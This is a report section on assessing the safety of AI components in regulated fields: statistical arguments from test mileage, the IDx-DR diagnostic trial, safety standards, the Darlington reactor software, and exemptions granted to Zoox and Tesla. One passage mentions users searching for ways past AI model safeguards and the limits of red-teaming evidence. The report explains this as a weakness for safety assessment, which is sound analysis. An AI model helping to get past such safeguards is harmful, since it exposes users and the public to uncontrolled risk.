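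This protects the assessor from hidden optimism, but it does not strengthen the evidence. Suppose the target is one death per 100 million miles, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident before any road testing that the cars are 100 times safer than that. The conservative method then reduces the required test distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. That is still a very long test, and the assessor must start with a belief far stronger than the claim being tested. Simulations would have to be extraordinarily realistic to justify that belief.

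### Bootstrapping

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) estimate the chance that a system will get through the next limited period without a mishap. They do not try to establish its lifetime failure rate. If that chance is high enough, the operator proceeds, and each safe period helps to justify the next.

In the simplest version, the assessor starts with a probability θ that the system has no dangerous fault at all and will never cause a mishap. If it does have a fault, let x be the chance that the fault would have stayed hidden during the operation so far. The probability that the system also gets through a future period k times as long is then

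(θ + (1 − θ)xᵏ⁺¹) / (θ + (1 − θ)x)

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that gives the worst result. With θ at 92 per cent and k at 5, that value is about 0.69, which means a fault with a 69 per cent chance of having stayed hidden so far and an 84 per cent chance of causing a mishap in the longer period to come. A much more dangerous fault would probably have appeared already, and a much milder one would be less likely to cause a mishap later. Even in this worst case, the system has a 95 per cent chance of completing that period without a mishap.

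The required belief in a faultless system depends on how far ahead the operator wants to go:

| Length of the next period, compared with all operation so far | Prior belief needed for 95% confidence of no mishap | Prior belief needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as long | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as long | 95% | 99% |

Past operation without failure adds a lot of confidence when the next period of operation is short. An assessor who gives the system an even chance of being faultless can still be 95 per cent confident that it will run without failure for a fifth as long as it already has. If the next period is a hundred times as long as the past one, past operation adds almost nothing, and the assessor's prior belief has to be as strong as the conclusion. An assessor who gives the system no chance of being faultless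 gets no assurance from this method, however long the clean record.

The periods measure total operation, so a growing fleet gets through them in less time. With a belief of 92 per cent, one year of safe operation supports a prediction about the next five years if the size of the fleet is constant. If the company has been adding cars at a steady rate and continues to do so, the prediction covers only about the next year and five months.

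Bishop and colleagues think a high θ may be plausible for a vehicle in a mine or factory, where a simple monitor can stop it before it hits anything, but they do not expect it for cars on public roads. For those cars, an assessor might believe that the mishap rate is below some very low limit, which works almost as well for a short time. In their example, a decision-maker has 80 per cent confidence that test cars have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. This supports steps three times as long as past operation, at 90 per cent confidence, but only for about the first million kilometres, because the small risk permitted by the limit then begins to accumulate.

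The condition is demanding for the company with 1,000 cars. If it held the belief with 92 per cent confidence, its 50 million miles would support driving another 250 million. But cars only as safe as human drivers would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one death over that distance. The company therefore needs strong grounds to believe that its cars will practically never kill anyone, which is a much bolder claim than that they are as safe as human drivers.

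*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk at a Safety-Critical Systems Club seminar, rejects bootstrapping from test mileage on public roads, arguing that it exposes other road users to undue risk even when the argument starts from a belief that the system is probably perfect. It argues that phased releases of software updates have the same problem. It proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead, so that the argument for each step draws on more than the mileage. The objection seems strongest at the first step, when there is no mileage and the argument rests entirely on the prior belief. If the company that wants to deploy also supplies that belief, the mathematics cannot correct for the company's optimism. Bootstrapping from mileage is still useful to a regulator, because it forces the company to state its belief as a number and to keep each step in proportion.

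### A trial that was large enough

Direct trials can be sufficient. For example, in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It gives a result without a doctor reading the pictures.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the decision. Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no history of diabetic retinopathy. Ordinary staff with four hours' training photographed their retinas for the system. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images, which expert readers graded without knowing the system's results. The system's maker, IDx, paid for the trial, but another company held the software so that IDx could not alter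 it.

Expert readers found more than mild disease in 198 of the 819 people with complete results, and the system detected 173 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, was 87.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 81.8 to 91.2. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears, was 90.7 per cent, with an interval from 88.3 to 92.7. Both published rates come from a statistical model, and the specificity includes a correction because the practices had sought out high-risk patients. The trial ruled out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent, as its plan required.

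A few hundred people were enough because the system made mistakes often, missing 25 people and raising 65 false alarms, and because the expert readers provided a trustworthy answer for each case. To show that the system missed no more than one ill person in 100,000, the trial would have needed about 300,000 people with the disease and no misses.

The FDA could also accept errors at this rate. A false alarm sends someone to an eye specialist, who can correct it. Ophthalmologists also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly detected 33 to 73 per cent of cases by the same standard. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes were having the recommended eye examinations at all.

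Even here, there is less evidence for the rarer and more serious cases. The system identified all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, but that result rules out only miss rates above 17 per cent.

### When past results stop applying

All these calculations assume that the system and its conditions of use stay the same, but a software update changes the system. Suppose the 1,000 cars drove their 50 million miles on ten successive versions of the software, each for an equal distance. The current version has then driven only 5 million miles, so the upper limit on its death rate is 60 per 100 million miles rather than 6. If the company claims that each version improved on the last, it has to show this. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it may be.

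If an assessor can justify the belief that an update did no harm, the miles driven before it still count as evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that allow earlier evidence to be reused in this way. Regulators sometimes make a similar judgement without the mathematics. According to Innolitics' summary of an FDA file, a later submission for IDx-DR contained no new clinical data. It relied on software checks and a usability study, and referred back to the original trial for the rest.

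Changed conditions are just as damaging. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory set of images, ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to less experienced photographers and partly to the expert readers' better pictures, which showed disease that the system's own pictures could not. Measured sensitivity also depends on how the disease is defined. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of such systems, reports a Dutch study in which a later version detected 91 per cent of cases under one grading standard and 68 per cent under another.

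For cars, the test miles must contain the same mix of roads, weather and traffic as the miles driven after deployment. A summer of driving is poor evidence about winter, and a single test car cannot sample every region where a fleet will operate. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating the failure probability separately for each kind of situation. An assessor could then recombine the estimates when the mix changes, although each would rest on less data. The paper still describes proof by mileage as impractical for rare catastrophes.

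An adversary changes the conditions on purpose. Suppose a component that reads road signs makes no mistakes in three million random tests, which puts its error rate below one in a million. Someone then discovers a pattern of stickers that makes it misread stop signs, and puts the stickers on every stop sign in a town. The component now fails at almost every junction, although the tests were sound. More random tests would have helped little, because the pattern might never have turned up in them. AI models whose users search for ways past the safeguards have the same weakness. Developers can pay people to search first, but if those people find nothing, the result depends on their skill, methods and time, and developers cannot use 3/n to turn it into a failure rate.

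## When have authorities refused outright?

An authority can refuse to allow a system if neither inspection nor testing can show that it is safe enough. The safety officer at the delivery robot's site might ban every machine there from using a neural network to detect people, and evidence about one particular robot would not lift that ban. The officer might instead refuse a licence to this robot, whose owner could return with better evidence. A moratorium would keep all such robots out until somebody works out how to assess them.

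### A ban that is not quite a ban

The best-known rule against AI in safety systems comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. It sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 fewer than one per 100 million. By the rule of three, a hundred units running day and night without a dangerous failure would take about four months to demonstrate the SIL 1 rate and about 340 years to demonstrate the SIL 4 rate.

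Part 3 of the standard, on software, has tables that recommend for or against techniques at each level. Milburn and Erskine (2019), writing about railway automation, report that AI is "positively not recommended" above SIL 1, with no recommendation either way at SIL 1. The chipmaker Analog Devices reads the standard the same way in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*.

The entry is narrower than these summaries suggest. Its full title in the 2010 edition is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it appears in a table of techniques for designing software architecture. It covers programs that monitor a running system for signs of trouble and work out how to respond. The table has no row for a network that detects pedestrians. "Not recommended" also does not prohibit the technique, since a developer can still use it by explaining why during safety planning and getting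 the assessor to agree.

Deleting the row would not help the developer much, though, because the rest of the standard still calls for engineers to trace requirements to code and verify the result. A neural network fails these steps for the same reasons as in aviation.

The older European railway software standard, EN 50128, also discouraged AI for fault correction at the higher safety integrity levels (SILs). Its successor, EN 50716, covers "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in general. It discourages the technique in safety functions and makes no recommendation for software below SIL 1. A draft amendment of April 2026, which iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces in part, leaves these recommendations unchanged because the committee considers standards for verifying AI in safety-critical fields still immature.

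The amendment clarifies that the table applies to the architecture of software that runs in service, and does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code. An engineer may therefore use a language model to draft code for a signalling system, but the code must meet the standard's ordinary requirements. The table still covers a neural network that reads signals from the cab.

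*Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report, is more flexible. It classifies AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can deal with them. Engineers should develop and review a component under those standards if they can. If the standards are not enough, engineers may still be able to identify the properties the component needs and find ways to achieve them, for example by adding a conventional supervisor that can override the network. The report offers no route for technologies where even this is impossible. However, it is only guidance, and an assessor can still hold a developer to the table in IEC 61508.

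### The reactor that waited for its software

At the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario, software alone decided when to shut down a reactor in an emergency, which was new in Canada. The software was conventional, with no learned component. Kelly's *Parnas Tables* gives its size as 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 lines of Pascal. It ran on two independent shutdown systems, which engineers had designed differently to make a shared fault less likely.

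The operator, Ontario Hydro, chose this design in 1982 with the agreement of the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board. But they had not settled how the Board would judge the software. By 1987 the Board had concerns about the software, and the station still had no licence when it was ready to start in the late 1980s. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011) note in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* that the testing had been surprisingly thorough. But the requirements documents were not detailed enough, and the Board had never evaluated a safety system of this kind.

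The Board turned to David Parnas, a software engineer, who proposed the following procedure for each shutdown system:

1. Ontario Hydro and the reactor's manufacturer wrote a mathematically precise description of what the system should do, in the form of tables.
2. Analysts went through the code and wrote a table for every subprogram, giving its outputs for all possible inputs.
3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and checked whether each mathematical difference changed the system's behaviour.
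4. The companies presented the results to the Board at a meeting led by an independent consultant.

In an invented example of what such a comparison can reveal, a subprogram should shut down the reactor when a temperature reaches 300 degrees. Just below that limit, it should keep its previous output so that it does not switch back and forth.

| Temperature | Required output | Output of the code |
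|---|---|---|
| Above 300 | Shut down | Shut down |
| Exactly 300 | Shut down | Keep the previous output |
| From 295 to just below 300 | Keep the previous output | Keep the previous output |
| Below 295 | Do not shut down | Do not shut down |

The programmer has written "greater than" instead of the required "greater than or equal to". A tester would notice the error only by trying exactly 300 degrees when the previous output was not to shut down, but anyone who compares the tables will see it.

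This evidence satisfied the Board that the shutdown systems would work correctly and safely, so in 1990 the Board granted the station a provisional licence for a limited number of years. It allowed no changes to the systems' software, because it could not easily have judged a change without repeating the whole verification. It also ordered Ontario Hydro to redesign the software so that engineers could maintain it.

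Wassyng and colleagues call the delay "extremely costly" but give no figure. They blame much of the difficulty on verifying finished software that nobody had designed for verification. For the redesign, Ontario Hydro built verification into development and kept the regulator informed while writing its procedures. The regulator could then audit a representative sample of the finished work, and the developers could not predict which parts it would choose. The first project still damaged the method's reputation. Lawford and Wassyng remark that people who want to dismiss the method often cite how hard and expensive that project was.

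The refusal at Darlington succeeded because the missing evidence was obtainable. Analysts could turn 20,000 lines of code into tables that another person could read and compare with the requirements. They could do the same for the network with two neurons, whose behaviour takes only a few rows to describe. A network that reads camera images is far too large for such tables, and nobody has precisely stated its requirements. A regulator who demanded the same evidence for such a network would in effect ban it.

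### Waiting for a method

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has said that some of its exclusions are temporary. Its March 2024 guidance keeps learned components out of the two most critical software levels and sets a stricter limit for unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in data without labelled answers. EASA will at first accept unsupervised components only at the level where failures have minor effects, because some of the methods for showing compliance, including those for generalisation bounds, are even less mature for unsupervised learning. It intends to revisit these limits once it has more experience.

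The same 2024 EASA guidance covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that can act under a person's full oversight (Level 2). It leaves out the highest level of autonomy, systems with authority to decide and act for themselves (Level 3). It also excludes reinforcement learning and any system that keeps learning in operation.

EASA's 2026 draft guidance covers some of these topics, but issuing guidance falls well short of approving a system. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the first rule proposal left reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for Level 2 systems or for Level 3 systems that a person can still override. The expected date for Level 3 systems that a person cannot override is 2050.

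One reason to exclude learning in operation is that a component that keeps learning soon differs from the one its developer tested. *Artificial intelligence* (2023), from the French rail safety authority EPSF, adds that after an accident, investigators need to replay what the component did, so the operator must freeze it before service and record its inputs in a robust "black box".

EPSF's position amounts to a conditional moratorium. In its note, EPSF concludes that railway systems with learned components cannot be authorised unless their developers can show how accurate each output is, keep outputs accurate in service and reproduce what the component did. It adds that some of the requirements probably need further research. EPSF acknowledges at the start that it has no expertise in machine learning, and the note does not examine in detail the case where a neural network makes the safety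 decision itself.

EPSF illustrates the accuracy requirement with a camera system that looks for obstacles on the track. If it detects a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, the train makes an emergency stop. If it detects smoke, the train accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because a fire beside the track could spread to a stationary train. Mistaking a person for a tree does no harm, since the train brakes anyway, but mistaking a person for smoke could be fatal. The authority can therefore learn very little from an overall accuracy of 99 per cent, and the applicant has to show how often the system is wrong when it reports "smoke" or "no obstacle".

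EPSF has published several questions that researchers still need to answer, including how to prove that training pictures represent the real railway and how many tests the safety target requires. The European target for a function whose failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident is one failure in a billion hours, the same order of magnitude as in aviation. An applicant may use a less demanding target if it can show that the railway will remain as safe as before. Until someone answers the open questions, EPSF has no reason to reject any particular design as unsafe, but an applicant will struggle to satisfy it.

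It is often less clear whether prohibitions on driverless vehicles reflect a judgement about safety. New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel while a vehicle is moving. Legislators wrote this rule long before driverless taxis existed, so it reflects no judgement about their safety, and no safety evidence can satisfy it. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial driverless services outside New York City, but she withdrew the proposal in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

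California came closer to a moratorium in the strict sense. Its motor vehicle department let companies test driverless cars but excluded vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, and did not propose admitting them until April 2025. Legislators wanted a firmer rule, and Assembly Bill 316 would have required a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle of that weight at least until the department had reported on the effects on safety and jobs. That report could not have come before 2029. The bill's supporters, including the Teamsters union, cited both safety and jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2023, saying regulators already had enough authority. Evidence of safety alone might not have ended that moratorium either, since safe driverless trucks could still replace drivers.

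### Does refusal cost lives?

The main objection to refusal is that it also harms people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* recounts that Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency, made this argument in 2016. He said that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before and that waiting for perfect cars would take a very long time.

In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) used a computer model to estimate how delaying the sale of driverless cars would affect road deaths. They compared a policy of allowing sales once the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. According to Gizmodo, they ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how the technology would develop. The early policy saved more lives "in nearly all conditions", according to the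 report as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The difference was thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

An early start can produce gains of that size mainly by bringing forward the time when driverless cars are much safer and do most of the driving. Suppose 35,000 people die on a country's roads each year. Driverless cars that are 10 per cent safer and do a fifth of the driving would save 700 lives a year. If they later became 90 per cent safer and did four fifths of the driving, they would save 25,200 a year. Reaching that later stage five years sooner would save about 126,000 lives.

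The result depends heavily on the cars improving faster because they are on the road. Kalra and Groves assumed they would, and Kalra compared them to new human drivers, who also need practice. This is plausible, since public roads produce strange situations that nobody thinks to simulate. But if a company could learn nearly as much from a small test fleet with human drivers ready to take over, most of the advantage of early sales would disappear.

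The benefit also depends on the public tolerating early deaths. Groves warned, in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, that if people were not prepared for them, the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years". In the example above, a 20-year delay would lead to 504,000 more deaths, four times as many as starting early would prevent. Ignoring the small number of lives saved at the beginning, starting early is worthwhile only if the chance of a backlash is below one in five. Nobody knows that probability, but a regulator can reduce it by limiting where the first cars drive and how many there are.

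More basically, the policy works only if someone can tell when the cars are 10 per cent safer. Demonstrating a death rate 10 per cent below that of human drivers takes about 51 billion miles of driving, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Demonstrating the same improvement for crashes of all kinds takes about 290 million miles, which a large fleet can cover. But a lower crash rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, and if the regulator wrongly infers a lower death rate from it, the early policy increases deaths from the first year.

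The objection is strongest where the existing system kills many people, as road traffic does. It is weaker for the French obstacle detector, because refusing it leaves a trained driver in charge on a railway that is already very safe. Darlington lies in between. Its reactors could not supply power while the station waited, and Ontario Hydro also ran large coal-fired stations, so the delay may have harmed people through air pollution as well as costing money.

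## How do exemptions work, and what do they ask for instead of a safety case?

An authority that cannot approve a system under the existing rules, but does not want to refuse it, may be able to grant an exemption. In road transport, the authority usually has to find first that the new vehicle is as safe as a compliant one, and that finding depends a lot on which parts of the two vehicles it compares.

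### The American rules

Manufacturers in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover brakes, lamps, mirrors, seat belts and other equipment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can exempt vehicles from these standards under 49 U.S.C. 30113 and its implementing regulation, Part 555. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* describes four grounds for an exemption.

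| Ground | What the manufacturer must show | Limit on numbers | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | It tried in good faith to comply, and complying would cause substantial hardship | Open only to manufacturers of at most 10,000 vehicles a year | 3 years |
| New safety feature | The feature is at least as safe as the standard requires | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |
| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would not lower safety unreasonably | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |
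| Equivalent overall safety | The whole vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies | 2,500 vehicles a year | 2 years |

Whichever of these grounds applies, NHTSA must also invite public comment and find that the exemption is in the public interest. It can attach conditions, and it can later change or end the exemption if the exemption is no longer in the public interest or if the applicant misled the agency.

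The time limit applies only to building the vehicles, so a car built in the last week of a two-year exemption may stay on the road for the rest of its life, under the conditions of the grant. A manufacturer that files a complete renewal application at least 60 days before the exemption expires can also keep building until NHTSA decides on the application.

The guidance requires much more evidence about missing equipment than about driving software. An applicant claiming equivalent overall safety must supply a detailed analysis with test results. NHTSA only suggests that the applicant also describe its ODD, test mileage, past crashes and safety case, so a company can apply without submitting a safety case. The agency uses any such material the applicant provides to judge whether an exemption is in the public interest and to set conditions, and the applicant may cite it as evidence of equivalent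 safety.

### A delivery vehicle with nobody inside

In February 2020, NHTSA gave Nuro, a Californian company, the first exemption of this kind for a vehicle with an automated driving system. Nuro's R2X was an electric delivery vehicle that carried groceries but no people, at up to 25 mph. NHTSA waived three requirements that are of little use in a vehicle with nobody inside: mirrors, a windscreen of approved glass, and a limit on how long the reversing camera's picture may stay on after the vehicle leaves reverse gear.

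Nuro applied for its exemption on the low-emission ground. NHTSA therefore only had to find that the exemption would not lower safety unreasonably, which is an easier test than equivalent safety. The agency required Nuro to report on its operations and to inform the communities where the vehicles ran.

The vehicle's design made this decision easier. The vehicle carried no people who could be hurt in a crash, and at 25 mph it had less than a third of the kinetic energy it would have at 45 mph. The exemption produced little evidence, though, because Nuro built only a small fraction of the 5,000 vehicles it was allowed over two years. In 2024 the company turned to licensing its driving software.

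Insurance Journal (2026) reports that NHTSA spent years reviewing several other applicants' petitions for vehicles without human controls and took no action on them. General Motors first petitioned in 2018 and never received an exemption.

### Zoox's route to paid rides

Amazon's Zoox makes a robotaxi that drives equally well in either direction and has two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel or pedals. In July 2022, the company announced that it had self-certified the vehicle as compliant with every applicable standard. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the record of the inquiry that followed, calls Zoox an outlier for not seeking an exemption. NHTSA demanded the basis for the certification in September 2022, opened a formal inquiry into 64 vehicles in March 2023, and inspected two of them. Its December 2024 inspection report listed multiple apparent violations.

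NHTSA and Zoox disagreed about how to apply rules that assume a human driver. NHTSA held that a vehicle must have certain hand and foot controls, windscreen wipers and mirrors even if nobody will ever drive it. Zoox maintained in June 2025 that it had certified its vehicles in good faith, under "a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. They never settled the point. Zoox applied for a demonstration exemption, and on 4 August 2025 NHTSA granted it and closed the inquiry. Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied with the standards.

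NHTSA granted this first exemption under a different section of the law, 30114, which allows exemptions for purposes such as research and demonstrations and does not require a finding of equivalent safety. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency used this section to exempt more than 460 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2025. Zoox's vehicles were among the first built in the United States to qualify.

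In its letter to Zoox, NHTSA (2025) set 28 conditions. Zoox could not keep fares. Its cars could drive only on listed roads, with speed limits of up to 45 mph around Las Vegas and 25 mph in San Francisco. They could not drive in heavy rain, snow, fog or smoke. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty at all times, ready to stop any car or have it pull over. Zoox had to report crashes within one business day. Every month it had to report each car's mileage and list unplanned disengagements of the driving system, connection losses of more than 15 seconds and episodes of hard braking.

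Zoox could run no more than 50 cars at once until it had filed reports on a full month of operation, supplied certain metrics, met with NHTSA and reasonably considered the agency's feedback. NHTSA blacked out parts of the published letter, and the rest sets no standard that Zoox's results had to meet before it could run more cars.

On 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after this grant, Zoox applied for an exemption under Part 555 on the ground of equivalent overall safety. NHTSA (2026) made the new exemption effective from 31 July 2026, four days before the demonstration permission expired, to 31 July 2028. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls it the first for a commercial robotaxi. The exemption lets Zoox put up to 2,500 vehicles a year into service and charge for rides, subject to state and local approval, but not sell the vehicles to the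 public. Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) reported on 5 August that paid rides were about to begin.

### Comparing the equipment but not the driver

NHTSA waived parts of eight standards for Zoox. Three help a driver see out: No. 103 on defrosting the windscreen, No. 104 on wiping and washing it, and No. 111 on rear visibility. The others are No. 108 on lamps and reflectors, No. 135 on brakes, No. 201 on impacts against the interior, No. 205 on glazing and No. 208 on protecting occupants in a crash. Zoox still has to meet the rest of each standard. When NHTSA announced plans to update Nos. 201 and 208 for driverless vehicles, for instance, it mentioned only sun visors and warning labels.

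An argument for equivalence usually starts from the purpose of a requirement. Standard No. 135 requires a brake pedal, but NHTSA's request for comments in the Federal Register (2026) explains that Zoox's vehicle has none because no human is meant to drive it. Since the pedal's purpose is to stop the car, the applicant shows that its electronically controlled brakes do so at least as well. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), a typical question in an exemption decision is whether the stopping distance is as good as that of a car with a pedal.

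A car can pass this comparison and still be dangerous. One test in the brake standard requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. Suppose a driverless car can stop within 60, but its neural network recognises a pedestrian half a second later than a human driver would. At 100 km/h the car travels about 14 metres in that half second, so it stops about 4 metres further on than a human-driven car that barely passes the test. If the network never recognises the pedestrian, the car won't brake for them at all.

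In a passage of the grant notice that Axios quotes, NHTSA acknowledges that no performance requirements exist for a driving system that replaces a human, and that it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when it decides on an exemption. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, also distinguished the vehicle from its driving system in an interview in Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). He was confident that the vehicle's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements, but said the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would operate appropriately.

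With conventional cars, the states license the drivers, so the federal standards never had to specify how well a driver must see or judge a situation. A comparison that covers only the equipment therefore leaves out both the human who drives a conventional car and the learned component that drives Zoox's vehicle.

A self-driving car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals needs no approval from NHTSA, however new its software is. NHTSA gained closer control over Zoox's driving software because Zoox left out the pedals, even though pedals have nothing to do with how well the software drives. Rob Grant, a former executive at the self-driving companies Cruise and Aurora, told Axios that the limits on NHTSA's authority would also make it easier for Tesla to certify its camera-only driving system.

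Zoox did make its own assessment of the driving software, which Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) describes. The robotaxi has no controls for a test driver, so Zoox could not build up supervised miles in it as its rival Waymo had done in its own cars. Zoox combined simulations, closed-course tests and road driving into a single figure for the total risk from the software, the vehicle and the people who support it. This is closer to a safety case than anything the exemption rules require. But Zoox decided for itself that the figure was low enough, and the public versions of its application and supporting documents are partly blacked out. To judge the figure, an outsider would need to know how closely the simulations match real streets, because so much of it rests on them.

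### Supervision after the grant

NHTSA dealt with the driving software mainly through conditions. The grant contains a permanent "enhanced oversight" condition, with the details in a separate Operational Authorization that the agency can replace without reopening the exemption. In the past NHTSA rarely set terms, and when it did, one list applied for the vehicle's whole life. It found fixed terms impractical for software that changes every few months and for services that may start in one low-speed district and spread across a city. The new arrangement also speeds up the first decision, because NHTSA can concentrate on what the vehicle does now and deal with changes later.

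*NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Donelson, summarises the conditions for Zoox. Remote assistants must be available at all times, and the cars may not run in bad weather. Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases and send monthly reports on disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA may change, suspend or revoke the authorisation at its discretion, and can order every vehicle to stop if it identifies an imminent danger.

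NHTSA lets the software carry passengers and checks the reports for signs of trouble, whereas with a safety case it would wait for a convincing argument first. This approach suits failures that are frequent and easy to see, such as blocking a junction, but it can also expose rarer ones before anyone is hurt. In July 2026, shortly before the grant, Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles for a software update because the cars might not detect heavy smoke. The 2025 conditions had barred the cars from driving in heavy smoke, but a car that failed to detect smoke could not detect that it was breaking this condition, so compliance depended on remote staff noticing.

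Monthly reports reveal much less about deaths. Showing that the cars' death rate is no higher than the human one would take 275 million miles without a death, and those 105 cars would need 52 years to cover that distance if each drove 50,000 miles a year. The cap allows a much larger fleet. If Zoox put 2,500 cars on the road at the start of each of the two years, they would cover 375 million miles before the exemption ended, at the same mileage per car. That distance would be informative as long as software updates along the way had not made the cars less safe. The larger fleet would also expose the public to much more risk, with about four deaths expected over that distance at the human average rate.

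### Tesla in the Netherlands

Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, the EU's law on vehicle approval, lets manufacturers seek approval for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain the conflict, describe the measures that ensure at least equivalent safety and environmental protection, and submit test results as proof. The European Commission decides whether to authorise the approval after a committee of member states votes on it. Until the Commission decides, a national authority may grant a provisional approval valid only in its own country, though other countries may choose to recognise it.

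On 10 April 2026 the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, gave Tesla's FSD Supervised an Article 39 approval. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road, stays ready to take over and remains legally responsible. It needed an exemption because the UN rules for driver assistance did not allow everything it does. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning organisation, says in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* that the main novelty is the combination of hands-off driving with manoeuvres the system starts itself, in towns and on rural roads. The RDW notes that Ford had already obtained an Article 39 approval for hands-off driving on motorways.

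Unlike NHTSA, the RDW had to examine how the learned component drives, because the exemption concerned the driving itself. Tesla has published some of its evidence in *Article 39*, an online dashboard that lists the exemptions Tesla sought and a study for each. The studies use incidence rate ratios, which divide the rate of an event with the system on by its rate in a comparison group. For lane changes on motorways, Tesla reports a ratio of 0.01 for minor collisions, meaning the rate was 99 per cent lower than for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Another part of the study covers 513 million lane changes in North America and reports that 2.5 per cent involved a warning from the driver-monitoring system.

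The comparison behind a hundredfold improvement needs careful checking. Drivers decide when to turn the system on, so they may use it more on easy roads or in light traffic, and they prevent some of its mistakes themselves. The North American data are also hard to apply to Europe, because the RDW says that the American version of FSD Supervised is not comparable to the European one. The American lane changes count as evidence for Europe only to the extent that the two versions are alike in the relevant respects, and that similarity needs its own justification.

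The RDW said it had checked whether Tesla's figures were complete, verifiable and accurate, and that its own data experts had rerun the statistical analysis. It compared test cars using the system on European roads with recent Teslas that lacked it and already met European safety rules. It also reported 24 million km without a relevant incident. *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process* (Alvarez, 2026) describes this account, which the RDW published in June, a day after the Dutch parliament had called in the responsible minister.

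By the rule of three, this distance rules out a rate above about one relevant incident per 8 million km. That is useful evidence about common kinds of accident, but a death rate up to about 18 times the 2013 American average would still be consistent with it, so the distance alone cannot support the equivalence finding for deaths. All of the driving also tested the system and its human supervisor together. If the people in the test cars paid closer attention than owners do in everyday driving, the results are too favourable.

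ETSC pressed the RDW on this weakness. It asked for evidence that the driver monitoring works, how much hands-off driving slows drivers' reactions, and how the system responds when a driver is holding a phone. It also asked whether anyone had tested the system in other EU countries, and cited American research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. These questions are reasonable because an average over careful test drives could hide a large increase in risk among inattentive drivers.

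The other member states were divided. EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* reports that the committee heard the Dutch case on 5 May 2026 without voting, and that Nordic regulators asked about speeding, winter safety and whether the name "Full Self-Driving" misleads buyers. ETSC (2026) reports that Lithuania, Estonia, Belgium and Denmark had recognised the Dutch approval by the end of June. A Danish motoring association said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour. Finland was still examining the matter, and its transport agency, Traficom (2026), expected the committee to vote in October.

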